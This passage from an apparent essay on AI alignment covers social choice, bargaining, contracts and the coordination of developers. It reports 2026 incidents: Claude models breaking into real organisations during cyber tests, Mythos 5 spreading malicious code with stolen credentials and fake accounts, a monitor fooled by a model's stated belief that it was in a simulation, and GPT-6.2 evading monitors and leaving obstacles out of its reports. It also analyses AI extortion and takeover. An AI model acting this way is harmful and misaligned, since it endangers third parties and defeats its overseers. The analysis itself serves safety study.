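- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the group ranks A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
- *No dictator.* There is no single voter whose preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting between pairs of options meets every condition in Arrow's theorem except consistency. Fair decisions are still possible under the theorem, but people have to give up at least one condition, and social choice researchers have studied what happens when they do.

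Giving up the unrestricted domain is often a small concession. The mushroom options run from least help to most. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that majority preferences never form a cycle if every voter has a favourite amount of help and likes an option less the further it is from that amount. The blunt voters break this pattern by ranking the middle option last. If they came to prefer a warning to a refusal and ranked the options C-B-A, option B would beat each of the others by two groups to one. So discussion can help people who still disagree if it leads them to see the options along the same line.

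Another way out is to give up independence, as the *Borda count* does. It gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that ordinary training on human comparisons in effect uses the Borda count when the raters differ in ways the training data doesn't record.

Suppose three of five raters rank the mushroom answers with refusing first, the warning second and helping freely third, while the other two put the warning first, helping freely second and refusing third. With two points for first place and one for second, refusing gets 6 points, the warning 7 and helping freely 2, so the warning wins. But if the developer never shows the raters the answer that helps freely, refusing beats the warning by three votes to two. The developer has changed the result by choosing which answers to compare, even though no rater has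 changed their mind about refusals or warnings.

The raters could also change the result by lying about their preferences. If the three cautious raters pretended to like the warning least, refusing would win with 6 points, against 5 for helping freely and 4 for the warning. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a rule picks one winner from three or more options, and any of them could win, then either the same voter's favorite always wins or somebody can sometimes gain by lying.

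Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that social choice should still guide alignment. They want developers to think carefully about whose feedback to collect, in what form, and how to combine it. Developers can't avoid these choices, because any method of training on several people's ratings combines them somehow. Developers could also ask raters how strongly they feel, which voters in Arrow's theorem can't express. But raters may exaggerate, and there is no common unit for comparing the strength of different people's feelings.

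A chatbot can also give different people different answers, which a parliament usually can't. This is close to the community customization that Leibo and colleagues recommend. It works for questions about mushrooms, where most of the risk falls on the person who asks, but not for questions about nerve agents, which could be used to harm others.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues claim in *Position* that no system trained on human feedback can closely represent diverse values, remain practical to train as it grows, and withstand both attacks and unfamiliar conditions all at once. Like Agarwal's result about verifiers, this rules out a method that meets every requirement everywhere, and leaves developers to decide which one to relax.

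### How much communication agreement takes

Arrow's voters submit their rankings without learning from one another, but in 1976 the economist Robert Aumann considered rational people who do learn from one another's opinions. He proved that if two such people start with the same beliefs, and each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then their estimates must be equal.

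Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, applied this approach to alignment by asking how long it would take people and AI systems to coordinate. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, then proved stronger limits.

In the model, N agents, some people and some AI systems, must agree on M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents know different things about the situation and may start with different beliefs. They tell one another what score they expect on average, and revise their expectations as they listen. They have agreed when any two agents' expectations for the same objective differ by at most a small amount ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

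Nayebi proves that in the worst case, however clever the agents are and however they organise the conversation, the number of bits they have to exchange is at least some constant times:

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Suppose the constant is 1, the logarithm is to base 2, and the agents want to agree to within 0.01. Ten agents with ten objectives would need about 6,600 bits, which is less than a page of text. A thousand agents with a thousand objectives would need about 6.6 billion bits. If they shared the work equally and each yes-or-no judgement supplied one bit, every agent would need to make about 6.6 million judgements.

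The minimum becomes impractically large if people want a separate objective for each situation. Even the simplified room with the vase had more than a billion possible states, so that room alone would need more than a billion objectives. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people will have to agree on a short list of values or decide which ones come first.

That conclusion is sound for the hardest cases, but real values may be easier to communicate, since language models already learn many of them from ordinary text. The bound still applies because somebody has to supply the information at some stage, but using existing text takes far less work than collecting millions of new judgements. Developers might then need only enough feedback to specify which of the values a model has learned should guide its actions.

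For a broad class of conversations in which no single message changes anyone's beliefs too abruptly, Nayebi proves a higher minimum that grows with the number of possible situations, D, and with how far apart the agents' beliefs were at the start. However, agents with unlimited computing power always reach agreement eventually, even from different starting beliefs, and Nayebi gives a procedure for doing so.

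Agents with limited computing power have to learn about situations by sampling them, so they can easily miss rare ones. If a disastrous situation comes up one time in a million, a thousand random tests will miss it about 99.9% of the time. Nayebi infers that *reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of situations. The proof supports a slightly weaker claim, that testers will leave some dangerous situations unchecked, which a particular system may or may not exploit.

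Nayebi gives an upper limit on how many steps one particular procedure might need to bring two limited agents to agreement. The limit exceeds the number of atoms in the universe when the agents have the same starting beliefs, one objective and very loose standards of agreement, but must also be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners. It is not a minimum for every procedure.

### When agreement becomes feasible

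In Nayebi's model, alignment is much easier when there are few objectives and few situations, or when the situations have structure that the agents can use. A coding assistant, for example, has to write programs that work and leave other people's files alone, and it can do both without a view on moral questions such as euthanasia. Testers can also concentrate on the situations where a failure would do the most harm, instead of covering all of them equally.

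For more general systems, Nayebi suggests corrigibility as a short list of objectives that people with different values might accept. Deferring to people and preserving the off switch come strictly before the system's task, so no amount of success at the task can make up for disabling the switch. With such a strict order, an agent that could always make itself slightly surer of its first priority might never start its task. The design tries to avoid this by applying the safety objectives to the agent's next step rather than its distant effects.

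The model's main omission is conflict of interest. Its agents are honest and face no adversary, which Nayebi presents as a best case because lying and noise can only make agreement harder. But honest people can have conflicting interests. The two sons who disagreed about moving the vase with their mother's ashes could talk until they agreed on exactly how likely it was to break and how upset each would be. They would then have reached agreement by Nayebi's definition, but they would still want different things.

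### Splitting a hundred

The mathematician John Nash published a theory for such conflicts in 1950. It starts from each side's *fallback*, which is what that side would get without a deal. Nash proposed four conditions for a reasonable deal:

- No other deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off.
- Two sides in identical positions get identical shares.
- The units in which each side measures its gains make no difference.
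- Removing deals that the two sides would not have chosen changes nothing.

John Nash proved that only one solution to a two-sided bargaining problem meets all four of his conditions. That solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal.

Suppose a deal between people and an AI system is worth 100 units of something they can divide freely, such as computing time. Without a deal, people would get 60 and the AI 10. The deal is worth 30 more than the two fallbacks together, and Nash's solution divides that 30 equally. People get 60 + 15 = 75, and the AI gets 10 + 15 = 25. The product of their gains is 15 × 15 = 225, whereas a split of 80 to 20 would give 20 × 10 = 200.

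Now suppose the AI becomes more capable, so that the fallbacks are 30 for people and 40 for the AI. The deal still creates 30, but the split is now 45 to 55. People get 30 less than before because they can no longer do as well without a deal.

Security work can therefore help people even if they make a deal with the AI. If better monitoring cut the AI's fallback from 40 to 20, the deal would create 50 instead of 30, and people would get 55 instead of 45. Under this theory, companies have a selfish reason to invest in safety, since they can get better terms from a well-contained system.

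By the same arithmetic, a party can gain by making threats. In the earlier example, people had a fallback of 60 and the AI had a fallback of 10. If the AI hides malicious software in a power grid, so that people's fallback would drop to 40 if talks failed, the AI gets 35 instead of 25, even though its fallback is still 10. Nash's solution is a reasonable guide to what two rational bargainers would accept, but it doesn't distinguish a party with something to offer from one that has learned to do damage. Anyone who wants to bargain with AI systems needs rules that reward offers without rewarding extortion, and bargaining theorists don't agree on how to tell the two apart.

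### Promises either side could keep

A plumber will mend a customer's boiler for money even if he doesn't share her goals. Some alignment researchers hope that people could similarly trade with AI systems that only partly share their goals. At present, a developer who discovers such a system will usually retrain it or shut it down, which gives the system a reason to hide its goals. In a deliberately silly example, a model that has developed a taste for swearing offers to tell its developer whenever the habit affects its work, in exchange for a blog where it can swear freely.

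To make this offer, the model has to admit that it is misaligned, and the developer can then take the information and retrain the model anyway. One proposed remedy is a sealed negotiation in which each side sends an AI delegate that knows its secrets. Afterwards, the organisers publish only the deal and erase the delegates' memories. But the deal can still reveal secrets. If the developer knows that a deal is worth 100 and that its own fallback is 60, it can infer from a split of 75 to 25 that the AI's fallback is 10.

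Nash assumed that both sides would keep their word. People could make their promises more believable by building a record of honouring small deals, or by handing the payment to a third party in advance. A record is persuasive only as long as breaking the next promise would harm their reputation more than it would benefit them, so it would be of little use for a deal over the control of a country. No company can make promises on behalf of humanity, or even its competitors.

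The AI also has to work out whether an offer is real. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, and a fake offer of amnesty would be a very effective way to catch misaligned systems. A developer could promise never to fake such offers and keep that promise for years, until the record was part of what new models learned in training, but its testers would have to give up a useful method.

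Promises made by an AI are at least as hard to rely on. It isn't clear who is making them, since one model can play many characters and run as thousands of copies, and its successor may not honor its agreements. People would also need to check that the AI was keeping its side of a deal. They can do this fairly well if it promised a vaccine or a piece of software, but much less well if it promised to stop concealing its plans. Checking that would require knowing what the AI is thinking, and Nanda sees no path to understanding this reliably. So the first deals would have to be about things people can inspect.

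Payment could also create the problem it is supposed to solve. If developers compensated only misaligned systems, a system with no hidden goals would have a reason to invent some.

### Contracts instead of a peace treaty

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want courts to make some of these promises believable. They consider AI systems of very roughly human ability whose goals differ somewhat from ours. The law treats such a system as its owner's property, so the owner may retrain or delete it at will, and the system has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein, a legal scholar and a philosopher, represent the situation with these payoffs:

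| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

For people, attacking means shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. For the AI, it means permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals. If the other side is peaceful, a side gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. If the other side attacks, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 by leaving the other alone. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

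Several obvious remedies fail in this model. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to lose everything. People could give it a right not to be shut down, but they couldn't credibly promise to respect that right as AI systems grew more capable. A treaty in which both sides promised not to attack would be unenforceable, because a successful attack might leave no courts and perhaps nobody to sue.

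Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, which corporations already have. An AI could then exchange a new vaccine for some computing time to use as it liked, and a court could enforce the bargain because the stakes were small. In their example, a buyer and a seller each end up with 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't. Without a contract, a buyer who took the goods and refused to pay would end up with 5. If a court can make her pay, cheating leaves her with only 2, so she is better off keeping her word.

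An attack ends trade that could otherwise go on forever. Attacking a peaceful opponent gains 2,000 once, and each trade leaves a party 2 better off than no trade. If both sets of payoffs are in the same units, just over 1,000 trades would be worth more than the attack, and Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of trades. Their argument depends only on whether AI systems respond to incentives, not on whether they are conscious or deserve rights.

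On these numbers, though, trade doesn't fully remove the danger. A side that expects to be attacked still does better to attack, because holding back would earn it nothing and trade would end anyway. Each side needs to be confident that the other expects peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that law can help with this too, by giving them a shared expectation to coordinate on.

The model also treats humanity as one player, which omits a problem that Salib and Goldstein themselves acknowledge. The company that shuts down a misaligned system gets the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system will fight back. A company might therefore provoke a conflict that humanity as a whole would rather avoid.

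Contract rights could also make later bargains worse for people. An AI that earned money and computing time would have more to fall back on if relations broke down. Trades that each left both sides better off might therefore shift the fallbacks from 60 for people and 10 for the AI to 30 and 40.

### When one side needs nothing

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power. A system that people can reliably control has little to bargain with. They concede that a system strong enough to overpower humanity might need nothing from us and risk nothing by attacking.

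Under Nash's theory, the second case looks bleak even if a deal is possible. Suppose an AI has a 99.9% chance of taking over the world and a 0.1% chance of destroying everything in the attempt. If the whole world is worth 100, then without a deal the AI can expect 99.9 and people can expect zero. A deal would save the remaining 0.1, and people would get half of that, or 0.05% of everything. This is better than extinction, and might be a lot if the AI settled other galaxies, but it gives people little reason to feel safe.

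Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to sell for longer than most expect, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose an AI can write 100 programs or repair 10 machines in a day, while a person can write one program or repair one machine. The AI is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to repair one machine, it could write 10 programs. If it gives a person 5 programs in exchange for a repair, it ends up with 5 more than if it had done the repair itself, and the person gets 5 programs for a day's work instead of one.

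The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living. If the AI could build a robot that did repairs for the price of half a program, it would pay the person no more than that, and the person might not be able to buy food. Horses probably still had a comparative advantage in something after the tractor arrived, but their work was worth less than the hay they ate. Comparative advantage also explains only why trading is better than doing everything yourself, and a strong enough party could instead take what it wants.

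More optimistic writers expect powerful AI systems to respect property anyway. Each system would know that a newer one would eventually overtake it, so it would not want to help establish a custom of robbing the weak. This is plausible if there are many AI systems with different owners and goals. However, those systems could also agree on a custom that protected outdated AI systems but not people.

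This matters even before a system is overwhelmingly strong. If an AI expected to need people's computers for only five more years, it could honour every contract until then and attack afterwards. People who foresaw this would have a reason to shut it down while they still could, and the AI would have a reason to strike before they did. Political scientists have studied the same problem between states, where a rising power cannot credibly promise to be gentle once it is stronger. Court-enforced contracts don't solve the problem, because the AI's promise has to cover a time when no court can enforce it.

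## Whether knowledge or cooperation is the tighter limit

If AI causes a catastrophe, it may be because nobody knew how to make the system safe, or because somebody knew but the people who built the system did not apply that knowledge. More research would help in the first case but much less in the second, because the knowledge would already exist.

Suppose a good outcome requires both knowledge and cooperation, with an 80% chance that researchers will find safe methods in time and a 20% chance that developers will use them. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 16%. Raising the first figure by ten percentage points would bring that to 18%, while raising the second by the same amount would bring it to 24%. Other things being equal, people should work on whichever is less likely, but they disagree about which that is.

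### Nuclear weapons and virus laboratories

In a 2025 essay, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that cooperation is scarcer than knowledge. He asked readers to imagine that AI had caused a catastrophe, and to estimate the chance that the people responsible had been following the best safety practices of the time. He thought the chance was very small, judging by the history of wars and engineering disasters. He mainly compared AI to nuclear technology, where engineers have more or less solved the technical problem. Power stations reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities when their owners want them to, but the danger of nuclear war remains because of institutions.

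Casper therefore expects AI safety to be an endless struggle, and wants the field to prioritize government capacity, transparency and preparation for disasters. He also thinks progress on alignment can do harm, because it speeds up AI development and makes models more useful to malicious people.

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that Casper had conflated two claims. Byrnes agreed that solving alignment would not be sufficient, and said that hardly anyone in the field believed it would be, but he considered it necessary. Without it, he argued, more and more people would get hold of a recipe for powerful systems that don't care whether humans live or die, and using the recipe would be very profitable. He compared alignment research to the invention of BSL-4, the strictest safety standard for laboratories handling dangerous germs. Some laboratories study potential pandemic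 viruses under much weaker precautions, but that doesn't make the strict standard a waste of time. In his view, some people should make safe methods cheap and easy to use, while others press laboratories to adopt them or argue against doing the research at all.

Byrnes also gave a low answer to Casper's question, although he expects superintelligence to cause human extinction. These views are consistent. If nobody has a method that works, reckless developers will probably cause the disaster first because they move faster, but careful developers might have caused it a year later. The proportion of disasters caused by reckless developers therefore can't show whether careful ones would have been safe.

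Casper answered that he was glad safe methods existed, and that he was addressing companies that focused on alignment more than its usefulness justified. He and Byrnes disagree more deeply about how much people already know. Casper thinks present alignment methods are more likely than not good enough for safety, while Byrnes expects future systems to be much harder to align. The nuclear comparison doesn't help settle this, because a warhead has no plans of its own and most of the problem is its owners' intentions. Alignment researchers doubt that this will be true of advanced AI.

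Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that the struggle would be endless. He expected systems far more capable than people within a few decades, and thought that smarter parties could solve most coordination problems, which would make today's institutional difficulties obsolete. People would have those few decades to hand control to some kind of successor, and whether it shared their preferences would be largely a technical question. Casper thought ordinary institutions were unlikely to lose control in this way, and warned that people can easily use such a view to justify harmful actions. Habryka replied that he didn't want humanity to lose control and was only predicting that institutions would change, as they had with the internet and mass democracy.

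Intelligence helps when people misunderstand each other or can't check each other's promises, but less when they want incompatible things. Habryka's argument also makes knowledge more urgent, since an AI system that mediates between rivals is useful only if both have good reason to trust it. And people would have to get through the intervening decades with roughly the institutions they have now.

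### Sealed tests that were not sealed

None of the AI incidents of 2026 was a catastrophe, but developers have investigated the causes of several. In July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations.

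The models were playing capture the flag, an exercise in which a hacker must find a secret on another machine. They were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to get into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

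The missing safeguards were ordinary. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Its prompts had also set no limits on where the models could look. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. In a letter, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

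Meta had the same trouble with the same supplier, Irregular. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) says that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model got onto the internet during a test and hacked another organisation. According to CTV News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular stressed this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That description is fair but not very comforting, because disconnecting a computer from the internet requires no new science.

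Anthropic had already built filters against help with biological weapons, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic also discovered that it had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which may teach them to hide that reasoning.

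People already knew how to prevent these failures, yet the failures don't fit Casper's argument perfectly. Neither Anthropic nor Meta gained anything by leaving a test connected to the internet. The cause was carelessness, probably made worse by haste, rather than a refusal to cooperate. An agreement between the two companies to slow down might have given their staff more time to check, but a shared testing standard with inspections would have addressed the problem more directly.

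### What a sealed test would have hidden

Disconnecting the models from the internet would have prevented the break-ins without changing how the models were inclined to behave. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, mainly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

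Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in its record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. The company could not find a single cause, and its pre-release tests had not shown signs of misalignment this severe.

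Anthropic's existing monitor, which read records of its models' actions and reasoning and raised the alarm afterwards, would also have failed. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written belief that it was in a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half. However, the filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three attacks it studied in depth. Developers leave such filters off in these tests to measure what a model can do.

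An earlier decision about training is harder to classify. Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and was rewarded only for accepting failure. The other did not get this training and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the training a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more training of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

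Anthropic had a safeguard available and put usability first, which supports Casper's view. But it had very little evidence that the safeguard would help, and some weak evidence that it made the model lazy, which supports Byrnes's view. With better evidence, Anthropic might well have chosen differently.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, so misconfiguration can't explain the incident that followed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about why newer models behave better. The reason may be better training, or the models may have noticed they were being tested.

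Anthropic's own figures don't show whether knowledge or cooperation is the tighter limit. In the company's simulated version of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating, correctly, that its surroundings were simulated. Nobody yet knows how to build a test that such a model can't tell from real work, so nobody can say how it would behave if it believed the harm was real.

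### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI successfully used a known safeguard when it tested GPT-6.1 Astra before release and found that the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what kind of work it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held the model back in late September, while competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers. However, OpenAI did not have a reliable way to train out the faults it had found.

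GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which rated the new model about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI compared it with GPT-6, so the results don't show how much it had improved on the cancelled model. Still, OpenAI had cancelled that model partly because of how it reported its work, and the next model it released was worse than GPT-6 in a closely related way.

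OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Being offline limits what a badly behaved model can do during training, but someone will eventually want to connect the finished model to the internet.

### Two companies and an expensive precaution

Developers can also neglect safety deliberately without being especially wicked. Suppose two companies each decide whether to spend three months on safety work before releasing a model. The work costs a company 3 in lost sales but makes a disaster less likely. That reduction in risk is worth 2 to each company, because a disaster caused by either would hurt both.

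| | B does the work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the work** | 1 each | A −1, B 2 |
| **A skips it** | A 2, B −1 | 0 each |

A is better off by 1 if it skips the work, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both skip the work and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had done it. This is *free riding*, the same collective action problem that the ten polluting companies faced.

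A fine of more than 1 for skipping the work would solve the problem if someone could enforce it. A cheaper way to do the same work would also solve it, without a treaty. If researchers found a method that cost 1.5, a company would gain 0.5 by using it even if its rival did nothing. This is a good argument for Byrnes's plan to make safe methods cheap.

Doubt about whether the work helps has the opposite effect. If there is only a 50% chance that the work does any good, it is worth an average of 1 to each company instead of 2. At the original cost of 3, two companies that both did the work would each lose 1, so they would not want even an enforceable agreement. Anthropic faced a similar doubt when it left the practice with impossible tasks out of Mythos 5. The public might still want both companies to do the work, because it would suffer from a disaster without sharing in the sales.

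A great enough danger would stop free riding if companies were sure that the danger was real and that an alignment method worked, because a company that failed to use the method would die along with everyone else. A company that puts the risk at 1%, and expects its rival to take that risk anyway, has much less reason to wait.

Companies have nevertheless paid for some safety work without a treaty. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because staff had been producing new ones faster than they could vet them. They found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. After the July incidents, the company paused its riskier environments for several weeks. It had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These measures cost real money, but they were short, and Anthropic decided for itself when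 to end them.

### What the promises bound anyone to do

A longer sacrifice would need firmer promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The table shows why, since a company that takes care alone does worst. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* now sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The public can embarrass Anthropic if it misses them, but can't force it to stop development.

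That summer, some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a nonbinding letter that called for more coordination on the speed of AI development. The company said it was already slowing down on its own where safety required it, and distinguished this from an industry-wide slowdown, which would need governments and some means of verification.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow how fast it improves its models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's one specific unilateral commitment was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This is more useful than a signed statement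 of support because outsiders can check whether the evaluators are there and what they may see. But a company could keep this promise and still speed up its development.

METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. This doesn't show that Amodei broke his word, because most of that year came before his essay and he had not promised that Anthropic would slow down alone.

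Later in September, six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. That commits them to very little, but the channel could be useful, since Anthropic started looking for its own break-ins only because OpenAI had disclosed one.

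The European Union has gone further by passing a law, the AI Act. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Regulators can keep a model off the European market, but the Act doesn't limit how fast developers may improve one. Governments can also delay binding rules, as the EU did in July 2026 when it postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028.

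A law also depends on what people know. Officials can easily check whether a company reported an incident. But before Anthropic released Mythos 5, it could not tell whether it had reduced the risk of biased reasoning enough, even though it had every transcript and the model itself.

### Evidence that a company can't publish

Any agreement to slow AI development would need someone to measure its speed. METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing yet to a trial of such measurement. From mid-August to late October, METR researchers studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. They found that benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Employees who used the most capable internal model judged themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These figures measure different things,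 so a treaty would have to specify which kind of speed it limited.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made the work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

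His second reason poses a problem for a treaty, because the evidence that would prove a developer was keeping to a limit might also help others exceed it. Inspectors could promise secrecy, as nuclear inspectors do, but rival governments would then have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing the evidence behind them.

Even inspectors with good access may disagree with the company about what a rule means. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. On her reading of the evidence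 and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have already reached the "dramatic acceleration" that the policy describes.

Whether a rival can trust an inspection also depends on its terms. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier METR review of its report on misalignment. It did not use the veto, and the reviewers expect different terms in future (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). An inspector who needs the developer's permission to publish can still be honest, but a rival would have good reason to discount a favourable report.

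Chips are easier to count than progress is to measure, so a treaty could instead limit the amount of computation that developers use to train a model. But a fixed limit would weaken as training methods improved. If they became three times as efficient every year, after three years the permitted amount of computation would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need researchers to tell them by how much.

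### A halt because there is no theory

MIRI wants a worldwide ban on developing smarter-than-human AI, and its researchers have proposed enforcing it partly by tracking advanced chips. They argue that without a theory to tell which superhuman systems would be safe, inspectors can't approve some and forbid others, so the ban has to cover all of them.

Such a ban needs less knowledge than most other rules but much more cooperation. A company can install a better monitor whatever its rivals do, but a halt fails if one capable country stays out. MIRI is therefore relying on governments to cooperate before researchers can learn to align a superintelligence. Its own experience gives reason for pessimism about the research, but the agreements of 2026 give little reason to expect governments to cooperate. MIRI could reply that governments have never seriously tried to, and that they might if they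 were as frightened as its researchers are.

A halt would also create the kind of endless institutional work Casper describes. As methods improved, training a dangerous model would take fewer chips, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller computing centres. If Casper is right that present alignment methods are probably adequate, people would give up the benefits of advanced AI mainly to prevent misuse, which narrower rules might also do. If Byrnes is right, the halt would give researchers time they badly need, provided governments let them continue alignment research that also helps people build more capable systems.

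Someone would eventually have to decide that the theory was good enough to end the halt. That would require judging whether its definitions matched real systems, and people might disagree. If American scientists accepted the theory and Chinese scientists did not, their governments could not find out who was right by counting chips.

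## Who holds which view, and why

Researchers who have read the same theorems and incident reports still disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. Surveys and studies of publications give some idea of which researchers hold which views and who they work with. Most cover narrower questions than whether alignment resembles physics or diplomacy, such as which research looks promising or how dangerous AI is, so they offer only indirect evidence on the larger question.

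### One word for three goals

Some of the disagreement is about what alignment research is for. Jha and colleagues argue that its three goals (avoiding an AI takeover, serving the social good and performing tasks reliably) can conflict. For example, training a chatbot to invent fewer facts gives users more reliable answers and reduces the misinformation they spread. But a researcher who fears a takeover may object unless the developer also adds safeguards, because a system that understands its own situation more accurately may be better at deceiving its testers. That researcher worries about AI that is too competent, though AI can also do harm by performing badly, as biased policing software does.

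Training a chatbot to flatter people less could cause a similar dispute. The chatbot would push back when a user got carried away by a pseudoscientific theory, but its developer would also gain some power over what people believe.

The groups also differ in how much speculation they accept. Researchers who want to prevent a takeover have to reason about systems nobody has built, and they expect the weaknesses of today's systems to disappear. Some researchers who study present harms call such risks hypothetical, or a distraction from real ones. Jha and colleagues reply that the difference is one of degree. Predicting that a recommender system will polarise a country also goes beyond what has been measured, as does inferring a model's real ability from a benchmark. That is true, but the degree matters because researchers can check a prediction about polarisation against a few years of data,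 while nobody can safely wait to see whether a prediction of takeover comes true.

Jha and colleagues also argue that, since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who put other goals first must find one implausible. But a sociologist might think a takeover quite likely and still study policing, because she knows a lot about policing and sees nothing useful she could do about the takeover. Researchers' work is therefore an unreliable guide to their beliefs, which is a problem for any study that classifies them by their publications.

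### What alignment researchers expect to work

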